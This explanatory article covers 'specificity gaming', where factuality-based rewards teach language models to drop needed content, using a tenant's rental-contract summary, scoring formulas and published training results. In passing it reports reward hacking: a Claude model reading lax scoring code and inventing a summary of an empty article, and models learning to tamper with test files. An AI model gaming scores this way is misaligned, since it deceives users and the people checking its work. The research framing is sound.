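# Specificity gaming in reward models and learned classifiers

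## What specificity gaming is

Specificity gaming is a fault that can appear when developers train a language model against an automatic score. The score rises even though the model's outputs become narrower and omit content the reader needs. This usually happens because the score penalizes false statements but not omissions.

Suppose a tenant asks a model to summarise a rental contract. The needed content, meaning the points an answer must contain to serve the person who asked, is six items: the rent, the start date, the deposit, who handles repairs, the notice period and the fee for ending the lease early. The model replies with one sentence that correctly states the monthly rent. Software that checks the sentence against the contract finds no error, but the tenant still doesn't know what leaving early would cost.

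One such reply is little evidence of specificity gaming, since a weak model may simply miss clauses. The term applies when replies that cover only rent score higher and training on that score has made them more common.

### How a score changes a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. Then they collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how good an answer is. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In this step, researchers call the language model the policy.

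A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, or score, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, describes. It is usually trained on pairs of answers. For example, a person picks the better of two summaries of the same contract, and training pushes the preferred summary's score above the other's. The Bradley–Terry model, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses, is a popular way to relate scores to choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B at 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent.

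A learned classifier has the narrower task of classifying whether a text has some property, for instance whether the contract supports a given sentence. Developers can turn its classifications into a reward by counting them. A truth-only reward penalises wrong or unsupported statements and gives nothing for completeness.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the answer gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) used a version called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, to train a model to make fewer factual errors. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to one prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. So if the policy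 writes eight summaries of the contract and the rent-only summary scores highest, the policy becomes slightly more likely to stop after the rent next time. This can happen even if the model has no intention to cheat and no information that a score exists.

Most recipes also include a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

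where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how much the movement costs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the reason plainly: a policy that maximises a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps its answers varied.

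This may not help the tenant much. The rent-only summary exploits no error, because the classifier is right that the contract supports the sentence. The KL penalty does discourage stopping early, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the starting model would end its summary after the rent one time in a hundred, and the trained policy does so nine times in ten. The penalty for stopping there, on the usual word-by-word estimate, is β times the natural logarithm of 90, or about 4.5β. With β at 0.05, that is roughly 0.2 points of reward, which a large enough gain in the score will outweigh.

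Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model and the trial-and-score loop. For each pair of answers, it raises the policy's probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference point. An automatic score can still influence training if it is used to choose the pairs. For their DPO experiments, Chen and colleagues drew ten answers to each prompt, ran an automatic fact-checker on them and looked for the pair with the widest gap in accuracy. The more accurate answers tended to be shorter, so DPO would have trained the policy to write shorter answers as well as more accurate ones. They therefore accepted only pairs whose lengths differed by at most about 10 per cent.

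### Measuring the summary

A claim is one checkable statement taken from an output. "The rent is 900 euros a month" is one claim, while "the deposit is 1,800 euros and the landlord holds it" is two claims. Factual precision is the share of an output's claims that the evidence supports. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of the needed content that the output contains. Detail level is the number of supported claims, including those the reader didn't need.

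To keep the arithmetic simple, let each of the six points take one claim. Four possible summaries then come out as follows.

| Summary | Claims | Factual precision | Coverage | Detail level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent only | 1 | 1/1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| All six points, all correct | 6 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 6 |
| All six points, deposit wrong | 6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5 |
| Rent plus five true but useless facts | 6 | 6/6 | 1/6 | 6 |

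On factual precision, the rent-only summary scores the same as the perfect one and higher than the one with the wrong deposit. Most tenants would probably rank them differently, though a wrong deposit can be an expensive mistake. Measuring the level of detail flags the rent-only summary but not the one full of useless facts, while measuring coverage flags both.

Measuring coverage requires knowing what content is needed. In the contract, that is a list of six items. For an open question such as "Who was this person?", nobody has the full list of relevant facts. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason most automatic fact-checkers concentrate on precision and lack a reliable measure of recall. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having language models write a rubric for each question, a checklist of the points a good answer should cover.

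Length is a poor substitute for any of these measures. Chen and colleagues count correct facts instead, because an answer can grow longer by adding false claims.

Win rate is how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's output to a comparison model's output for the same prompt, without counting claims. If the judge prefers the trained model's summary for 40 contracts out of 100, the win rate is 40 per cent. Chen and colleagues compare against the model as it was before training, so a win rate below half is a sign that training made the answers less helpful overall. Wang and colleagues object that a preference between two whole answers does not identify which content is missing.

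### Similar names and neighbouring faults

Specificity gaming is a special case of specification gaming, and the two terms are easily confused. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define the broader term as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead. In specificity gaming, the literal objective is "no unsupported claims" and the intended outcome is a useful summary. A model can meet that objective by leaving things out.

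A model can also game a specification by inventing content, rather than by leaving out true content as the tenant's model does. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test settings for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. One asked a model to summarise an article from a file that was in fact empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older Anthropic model, read the scoring code, which checked little beyond the format, and so made up a summary of the missing article.

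Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues treat "reward hacking" as another name for specification gaming, as do many other researchers. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the phrase covers two things. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces high-scoring behaviour that the developers did not want. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task set in its prompt, which can happen without a faulty training reward. The rent-only summary is misspecified-reward exploitation if training produced it. It is task gaming if the model gives only the rent because every error loses marks under the rules in its prompt. The distinction matters in practice because repairing the training reward may not fix a habit that came from somewhere else.

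The word "specificity" can be confusing because in statistics it means the true-negative rate, the share of truly negative cases that a test labels negative. If a classifier that looks for supported claims is given 100 unsupported claims and rejects 90 of them, its specificity is 90 per cent. This kind of specificity is a property of the classifier and is unrelated to how narrow a summary is.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives "specific" a further meaning, calling a reward model specific if it gives equally good answers equal scores, within some tolerance. One example is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, which has several right answers. Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both answers were correct, and gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8. A policy trained on such scores can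 learn preferences unrelated to quality. Scoring equally good answers differently is a separate defect from ignoring missing content, and a reward model may have either without the other.

Three other faults can also leave the tenant badly served, and a score may treat each of them differently.

- **Padding** adds words without adding information. The summary gives all six points, then repeats them in a closing paragraph and thanks the tenant for asking. Factual precision and coverage can both stay perfect.
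- **Filler claims** are supported claims that do not help to answer the question: the contract runs to nine pages, its clauses have numbers, both parties have signed it.
- **Vagueness** keeps the topics and loses the substance. "The contract sets a rent, requires a deposit and has rules about leaving early" is true throughout, and the tenant cannot act on any of it.

Filler claims are common. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of training methods, found them in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that answers at length. Chen and colleagues saw an extreme case in early experiments when they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer has both faults, since it leaves out the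 needed content and fills the space with something safer.

Vagueness is close to the opposite of specificity gaming, although factual precision can be perfect in both. The rent-only summary is exact about the one thing it mentions. Coverage exposes a vague summary only if the checklist items are specific enough. The vague sentence satisfies "mentions the deposit" but not "gives the deposit as 1,800 euros". Abstention, where a model openly declines to state a point it is unsure of, differs from both because the tenant at least learns that something is missing.

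### What researchers call it

"Specificity gaming" is not a standard term, so searching for it will not find the relevant work. Chen and colleagues describe reward hacking through less detailed answers. Wang and colleagues describe a "refusal-to-richness trade-off" and models that learn to say less. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues use "reward gaming" in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2023) for the broader problem, in which a reward learned from human annotations scores undesirable patterns highly and training amplifies them.

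The label most likely to mislead is "length hacking". Chen and colleagues use it for answers that get shorter. Elsewhere it usually refers to answers that get longer, because many reward models favour long text, so a paper on length hacking may be about padding. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) lists length hacking among the best-documented forms of reward hacking, and the studies it cites found that scores rise with length and that outputs get longer after training.

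### An older case in machine translation

The problem is older than language-model training. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed a score for machine translation based on precision, the share of a translation's words and short word sequences that also occur in human reference translations. They noted that the two-word output "of the" would get full marks for single words and for word pairs against references of 16 to 18 words. Ordinary recall could not fix this, because references word the same idea differently and a good translation uses only one wording. They instead multiplied the score by a brevity penalty, which equals 1 when the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the output's length and r the reference's. For "of the" against 16 words the factor is e^−7, or less than a thousandth. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation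 Evaluation*, likened the penalty to a "cheating detector", but systems could still get around it. BLEU compares total lengths over a whole test set, so long translations in one place make up for short ones in another. Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, in *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, built a system that deleted 8 to 10 per cent of its input, in whole sentences, with no significant loss of score. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, showed that systems tuned on a common variant of BLEU for single sentences produced translations that were too short, because the variant raised the precision part slightly but left the brevity penalty unchanged. Lavie, Sagae and Jayaraman, in *The significance of recall in automatic metrics for MT evaluation*, questioned the emphasis on precision,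 since scores in their experiments agreed best with human judges when almost all the weight went to recall.

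## Why leaving content out can raise a score

Suppose the model summarising the tenant's contract has written part of its answer and could add one more claim. Let T be the number of claims so far, S the number of those that the evidence supports, and p the probability that the next claim is right. Adding the claim raises the expected score if p is above a threshold, which depends on the scoring formula, and lowers it if p is below.

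### The bar for one more claim

Plain factual precision is S/T, where S is the number of correct claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims. Adding a claim with probability p of being correct changes the expected score to (S + p)/(T + 1), which is higher than S/T only if p is greater than S/T. The new claim therefore has to be more reliable than the average claim already in the answer. If nine claims out of ten are right, adding an eleventh with an 85 per cent chance of being right lowers the expected score, even though most readers would want it. A model that starts with its most certain claim can't raise its expected score by adding more, because every remaining claim is less certain.

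Chen and colleagues use a smoothed version, S/(T + 1), which avoids division by zero when an answer has no claims. Under this version, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being supported is above S/(T + 1). *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rewrites the score as precision times T/(T + 1), so at equal precision a longer answer scores higher. The extra factor is 0.5 for one claim, 0.83 for five and 0.98 for 45. Chen and colleagues' starting model wrote about 45 claims per answer before they trained it. Smoothing therefore gives a model a substantial reward for writing five claims instead of one, but very little for writing forty instead of thirty.

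An F-score also needs a figure for recall. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, take K, the number of correct claims they expect in a good answer, and set recall at S/K with a ceiling of 1. While S is at most K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall simplifies:

F = 2S/(T + K)

Adding a claim with probability p of being correct changes the expected F-score to 2(S + p)/(T + K + 1). This is an improvement if p exceeds S/(T + K), which is half the current F-score. Since the F-score cannot exceed 1, this threshold cannot exceed 0.5, so adding any claim that is more likely right than wrong raises the expected score. But once S reaches K, recall stays at 1 and only precision can change, so the threshold jumps back to S/T.

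*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves a counterpart of the half-F rule for classifiers that label items as positive or negative. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, F1 (the F-score with equal weights) is highest when the classifier labels as positive every item whose probability is at least half the best achievable F1. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same threshold by setting the derivative of F1 to zero.

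Lipton and colleagues also point out two odd consequences. The first is that an item's label depends on the other items in its batch. An item with probability 0.1 is labelled positive if it is the likeliest in its batch, but not in a large batch where every other item has probability 0.5, because the threshold there is about one third. The second is that a classifier that cannot tell its items apart does best by labelling all of them positive. For a model writing answers, the equivalent is to state everything it can think of until it reaches K, which is the opposite fault from saying too little.

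A fourth kind of reward gives one point for each true claim and takes away c points for each false one. If a claim has probability p of being true, adding it changes the expected score by p − c(1 − p), which is positive when p exceeds c/(1 + c). Penalties of 1, 3 and 4 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.8. Luo and colleagues derive the general threshold, u₂/(u₁ + u₂), for a reward in which a true claim gains u₁ and a false one loses u₂. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) starts instead from the confidence t that an answer to an exam-style question should require, and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the preprint gives 2, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) notes.

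This threshold does not depend on the rest of the answer, so developers can decide in advance how confident a model should be before it states something. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses a rescaled version of the rule, warns that such a rule supplies an incentive but does not ensure that the model's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate. By Luo and colleagues' bound, though, a wrong decision loses at most 0.4 points per claim if the estimate of p is off by at most 0.1 and c is 3.

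When a reward is all-or-nothing, adding an uncertain claim cannot raise an answer's expected score, however likely the claim is to be right. Each new claim multiplies the chance of an error-free answer by the probability that the claim is right given that the earlier ones are, and this probability is at most 1 even if errors tend to occur together. Chen and colleagues observe that a model can produce one correct fact far more easily than 50 without a mistake. If claims are independent and each is 98 per cent reliable, an answer with 50 of them passes only 36 per cent of the time.

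The safest answer under this reward contains no claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which "I don't know" earns full marks. Wang and colleagues gave a fixed penalty to answers too short to judge, which moves the optimum to the shortest answer that avoids the penalty. If the score is precision, an answer with no claims gives 0/0, and the evaluator has to choose how to count it. That choice can matter a lot. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, one method produced so many answers without claims that its precision on one set of prompts was 0.101 when those answers counted as zero and 0.781 when they were excluded.

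Scoring by coverage alone has the reverse problem. Each attempt at a needed point adds p/K to the expected score, where p is the chance that the attempt is right and K is now the number of needed points, so even a guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right helps.

### The rental contract, point by point

Suppose the model's chances of getting the six needed points right are 0.98 for the rent, 0.95 for the start date, 0.90 for the deposit, 0.80 for repairs, 0.60 for the notice period and 0.40 for the fee for leaving early. The model adds the points in that order, and K is 6. The table shows the expected score after each claim, with the highest in bold.

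| Reward | One more claim helps if | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain precision | p > S/T | **0.980** | 0.965 | 0.943 | 0.908 | 0.846 | 0.772 |
| Smoothed precision | p > S/(T + 1) | 0.490 | 0.643 | 0.708 | **0.726** | 0.705 | 0.661 |
| F-score, K = 6 | p > F/2 | 0.280 | 0.483 | 0.629 | 0.726 | 0.769 | **0.772** |
| +1 if true, −3 if false | p > 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.72 | 2.32 | **2.52** | 1.92 | 0.52 |
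| All-or-nothing | never | **0.980** | 0.931 | 0.838 | 0.670 | 0.402 | 0.161 |
| Coverage alone | always | 0.163 | 0.322 | 0.472 | 0.605 | 0.705 | **0.772** |

The rent-only summary scores highest under both plain precision and the all-or-nothing reward. Going from one claim to six lowers the score by 0.21 under precision and by 0.82 under all-or-nothing. Smoothed precision and the penalty of 3 both give their highest scores at four claims, but the four-claim summary leaves out how the tenant can end the lease.

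Under the F-score, the best summary keeps all six claims, although the fee narrowly qualifies, with a probability of 0.40 against a threshold of 0.385. The result also depends on K. With K at 3, the expected F-score is 0.943 after three claims and 0.941 after four, so the best summary stops at the deposit. Luo and colleagues follow a common practice and set K to the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers in a subject area. If those models all write answers with few supported claims, K will be low. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that changing the pool of models could shift the F-score of identical answers by more than 0.1.

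### What a count of claims leaves out

A tenant who is thinking of moving out most needs to know the notice period and the fee, which are the two least certain points. Every formula in the table gives them the same weight as the start date. Under Luo and colleagues' general form, if a correct statement of the fee added 5 points and a wrong one still subtracted 3, the confidence needed to include the fee would fall from 0.75 to 0.375, and the fee would meet that threshold. But someone would first have to assign the fee that higher value in the scorer.

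Leaving the fee out may still be right, because the model is more likely wrong than right about it, and a wrong figure could cost the tenant money. The four-point summary is bad because it gives no sign that a fee exists.

Filler makes the problem worse. Suppose the model can also state, with 99 per cent reliability, how many pages the contract has and that both parties have signed it. Replacing the notice period and the fee with these two claims raises the expected F-score from 0.772 to 0.935. Adding the notice period back then lowers it to 0.925, because the useless claims have already completed the quota of six. Under plain precision, the page count alone has an expected score of 0.99, and adding the rent lowers that score.

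In the score, p is the chance that the checker accepts a claim, which can differ from the chance that the claim is true because checkers make mistakes. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two annotators labelled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, 97 per cent of the automatic checker's acceptances were correct, but only 65 per cent of its rejections were. A true claim for which the search finds no evidence gets the same label as a false one, so an obscure but needed fact can fall below the threshold even when the model knows it. The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* errs in the other direction. It is zero only if the retrieved documents contradict the answer, so a claim that they don't address passes.

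### When training reaches the shortcut

The training algorithm compares the scores of answers the policy has written, so the best possible answer has no influence until the policy writes it. Suppose half the answers in a group give only the rent and half attempt all six points. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the rent-only answers average 0.98 and the six-point answers 0.16, so training pushes the policy hard towards rent-only answers. Under smoothed precision, the averages are 0.49 and 0.66, so training moves the policy towards six-point answers, even though a four-point summary would score higher than both.

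It therefore matters how often the starting model writes short answers. Chen and colleagues trained on about 16,000 answers, four for each of about 4,000 prompts. In a run of that size, a kind of answer that the starting model writes one time in a hundred would appear about 160 times, while one it writes one time in a million would probably never appear. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) makes this point about correct solutions to hard problems, many of which are so improbable that they are "effectively invisible under finite sampling".

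Omission is easier for a policy to find than most shortcuts because the policy can drop one claim at a time, and ordinary variation in summary length produces each step. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a five-claim summary scores 0.402, compared with 0.161 for a six-claim one. A four-claim summary scores higher still, and the score keeps rising until the summary states only the rent.

Studies of cheating on coding tasks give some idea of how much a model's starting point matters, though a model is less likely to stumble on rewriting a test file than on giving a short answer. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and the file that tested their solutions, so a model could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the test. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others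 on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2 per cent of which involved cheating. In the reinforcement learning that followed, two of these models reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 per cent, while others cheated only occasionally and one hardly at all.

Fine-tuning could also teach a model to give short answers. Before reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest precision, which favours answers with few claims. The number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, but later training with smoothed precision and a relevance term raised it to 29.

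In coding, too, the starting rate only partly explains how soon a policy learns to cheat. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs and looked for the step at which at least half of a policy's answers cheated. Some policies that cheated more at the start took longer to reach that step. Policies reached it sooner when more answers were sampled per prompt or when prompts were ordered from easy to hard, and repeated runs of the same training setup gave different results. Nobody has done the same for omission, but a larger group of sampled answers is also more likely to contain a short one that outscores the rest.

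The other limit is the KL penalty. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works from a standard result: the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty gives each output a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose a policy can only choose between rent-only and six-point summaries and cannot become more accurate at either. The starting model writes the rent-only version one time in a hundred. Training on the all-or-nothing reward multiplies the odds of that version by e^(0.82/β), so the rent-only share rises to 5 per cent at β = 0.5, 38 per cent at β = 0.2 and 97 per cent at β = 0.1.

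This argument depends mostly on the assumption about accuracy. A policy that could learn to write only correct six-point summaries would gain little reward by shortening them. Dymetman proves that, for a reward of one or zero, the ideal policy at very small β is the starting model with its failing outputs removed and the proportions among the rest unchanged. For the contract, rent-only summaries would then make up about 6 per cent of the total. But to reach that ideal, the policy has to learn to tell correct long summaries from incorrect ones, which is harder than learning to stop after the rent.

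Dymetman illustrates the problem with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, where a sequence passes if its first and last symbols match. The policy sees only the previous symbol when it chooses the next, so it cannot reliably make the first and last symbols match. At β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent of its probability on three zeros, one of the nine sequences that pass. Other policies with the same limit could have stayed much closer to the ideal mixture, but fewer of their outputs would have passed. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

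In practice, β is far smaller than in these examples. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that with β at 0.001 their policy exploited the all-or-nothing reward with overly short answers, while at 0.003 its answers stayed informative. The formula alone does not explain this, because at either value even a modest gain in reward would outweigh the penalty if training ran to its optimum. How far training gets before it stops probably matters as well; in their main experiments they halted it when any general benchmark fell by more than 10 per cent. A β of 0.003 is not the safe minimum for every model, since they used 0.001 for the larger of their two main models and its win rate on a test of general helpfulness barely changed. Dymetman notes that some recent recipes drop the KL penalty altogether.

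## What happened when models were trained to avoid unsupported claims

Two groups have trained small open models with all-or-nothing rewards that gave no credit for completeness. Chen, Asai and colleagues found in 2025 that their models dropped mostly false claims and kept nearly all the correct ones, but Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that theirs dropped content the reader needed. Both results depend on automatic fact-checkers, and part of the disagreement comes from what those checkers measure.

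### How an automatic fact-checker works

Most checkers of long answers work in three steps, illustrated by the prompts Chen, Asai and colleagues used in their evaluation. First, a language model splits the answer into claims. It separates facts that share a sentence, replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone, and leaves mistakes uncorrected. It skips opinions and advice. Hedging does little to exempt a claim from checking, because the model still extracts the underlying fact from a sentence with "may be" if documentation or common reports could confirm it.

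The checker then looks for evidence on each claim, either in web search results or in a fixed set of documents. For a biography, Chen, Asai and colleagues retrieved ten 100-word passages about the person.

In the last step, a model compares each claim with the evidence and labels it supported, contradicted or inconclusive. "Inconclusive" covers claims that the evidence doesn't settle, claims on which sources disagree, and claims whose subject is unclear. Factual precision counts only supported claims as successes. Suppose the tenant's summary includes a sentence with two claims: "The landlord holds the deposit and must return it within 30 days." If the contract confirms the first claim but doesn't mention the second, the second lowers precision as much as a made-up claim would, even if local law does set a 30-day limit.

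*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* traces this method through three systems. FActScore, from 2023, split biographies into single facts, but its way of extracting them suited only biographies. SAFE, from 2024, covered other subjects and added two steps, one to rewrite vague references and one to discard claims irrelevant to the question. VeriScore, also from 2024, omits the relevance step on the grounds that it discarded many checkable claims. It extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and it reads the surrounding sentences while doing so, which makes the rewriting step unnecessary. Without a relevance step, however, VeriScore gives full credit for filler claims.

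These checkers are also noisy. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the models. Precision figures from studies that use different checkers are therefore hard to compare.

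All three steps start from the answer, which supplies the claims to check, so the same prompts can score any answer to any question. Measuring coverage requires a separate list for each question of the facts an answer should include. *Beyond Precision* (2026) builds this list by extracting facts from documents retrieved for the question, then checks which of them the answer mentions. VeriScore's recall figure doesn't use such a list. It compares the number of supported claims with a typical number, which an answer can reach with filler. Wang and colleagues made a list for each question, so their study can show omission directly.

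### Five rewards on two models

Wang and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the output of its larger R1 model. Half of the 4,000 training prompts were questions about a supplied document, and half were open requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each model, they varied only the reward.

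Three language models produced the rubrics. Two of them each wrote a list of required and optional points for every question, and a third merged the lists into one of at most 25 points. During training, a judge model labelled every sentence of an answer as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not factual, and marked each rubric point as covered or missing. The rewards combine four quantities:

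- G is 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradictory, and 0 otherwise.
- C is rubric coverage. It rises to 0.8 as the answer covers the required points, and the optional points add up to 0.2 once all the required ones are there. An answer with three of six required points gets 0.4.
- F is the number of supported sentences.
- R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one that the untrained model wrote, and 0 otherwise.

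The truth-only reward is G, and the rubric-only reward is C. A third reward, G + 0.1 log(1 + F) + 0.1R, adds general bonuses for detail and preference, adapted from the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The remaining two, 0.5G + 0.5C and 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R, mix truth with the rubric.

For the main evaluation, Wang and colleagues used four sets of 256 questions. FACTS Grounding contains questions about a supplied document, LongFact contains open factual questions, and the other two sets are for biographies, one with a Wikipedia article to read and one without. "Grounding" in the table is the share of answers with no unsupported or contradictory sentence. The last two columns cover tasks unlike the training data. CL-bench scores answers against checklists written for each task, and the creative writing figure is a win rate against a fixed comparison model.

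| Model and reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Truth-only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Rubric-only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| Truth, detail, preference | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Truth, rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
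| Truth, rubric, preference | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek 8B, untrained | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| Truth-only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Rubric-only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |
| Truth, detail, preference | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Truth, rubric | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Truth, rubric, preference | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |

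With the truth-only reward, Qwen's grounding nearly doubled, while its coverage fell by about a quarter. DeepSeek's grounding rose from 0.206 to 0.512, its coverage fell by more than half, and its number of factual sentences dropped from 19.4 to 8.6.

In the DeepSeek results, the appendix's per-test figures for the truth-only reward average to the table's "truth, detail, preference" row, and vice versa, so two labels were probably swapped. If so, truth-only coverage fell to 0.223 rather than 0.163, which is still a loss of almost two fifths. The appendix averages for the reward with truth, rubric and preference also differ somewhat from the table's, at 0.451 for grounding and 0.436 for coverage.

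The losses of content in the table occurred even though the rewards already discouraged very short answers, the crudest form of specificity gaming. Wang and colleagues had included the fixed penalty for answers too short to judge in all five rewards because answers shrank sharply within a few training steps in early truth-only runs on DeepSeek.

### Where Qwen's coverage fell

The average for Qwen hides large differences between the four tests. These are the truth-only results, averaged over the two judge models that Wang and colleagues used:

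| Test | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 0.603 | 0.429 |
| LongFact | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| Biographies with an article | 0.592 | 0.606 |
| Biographies from memory | 0.388 | 0.037 |

The study's clearest evidence of specificity gaming comes from FACTS Grounding, the test closest to the tenant's situation because the model is given the document. After training, both judges found less of the needed content in the model's answers, and the number of factual sentences fell from 9.5 to 4.6.

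LongFact is an exception. Grounding rose from 0.17 to 0.33, the answers lost only about three of their 23 factual sentences, and coverage did not fall. So a truth-only reward does not always reduce coverage, at least on open questions where the model initially covered little of the rubric.

For the biographies with an article, one judge's coverage score fell from 0.824 to 0.684 while the other's rose from 0.360 to 0.527, so the small gain in the average is little evidence that coverage improved.

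Writing biographies from memory accounts for about 70 per cent of the overall fall in coverage, but the truth-only reward can't fully explain the drop on this test. Coverage fell below 0.05 with all five rewards, including the one based only on coverage, so something else must have gone wrong in training or in the evaluation. Wang and colleagues set the test aside on the grounds that it depends on what the model knows, but that doesn't explain why the untrained Qwen did so much better. Excluding this test, Qwen's average coverage falls from 0.483 before training to 0.433 after, a loss of about a tenth.

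Two of the rows may be swapped, but DeepSeek's coverage fell on all four tests whichever one is the truth-only row.

### The other four rewards

The rubric-only reward produced the opposite fault. Coverage was highest on both models, but Qwen's answers grew to 36 factual sentences, and fewer than one in ten answers was free of unsupported statements. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency in models trained on rubric coverage.

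General bonuses for detail and preference had mixed results. On Qwen, they restored the length of the answers but apparently not the needed content, since coverage was 0.418, compared with 0.459 before training. Wang and colleagues conclude that such bonuses can't identify what is missing. But the biographies from memory also distort this comparison. Without them, coverage with these bonuses rises from 0.483 to 0.545, so the bonuses may have worked better on Qwen than Wang and colleagues suggest. The bonuses clearly failed on DeepSeek, where coverage fell to 0.223, or to 0.163 if the labels are reversed.

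With the simple mix of truth and rubric rewards, DeepSeek's grounding reached 0.499, almost as high as with truth alone, and its coverage was 0.457, well above the untrained model's. So DeepSeek could have kept most of the content it lost under the truth-only reward without hurting its grounding. On Qwen, however, the same mix raised grounding only from 0.214 to 0.258.

Truth-only training also made both models worse at tasks unrelated to fact-checking. Qwen's win rate in creative writing fell by about half, and DeepSeek's score on CL-bench fell by about three quarters. A story contains few facts to check, so the models may have learned a general habit of writing less. Wang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek declined more because it had learned its long answering style by imitation, and training could easily overwrite that style, but they did not test this. Only training with a reward that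 combined truth, rubric and a small preference term improved both models on grounding and both outside tasks. However, DeepSeek's win rates in creative writing are so low that its gain from 0.046 to 0.058 could be chance.

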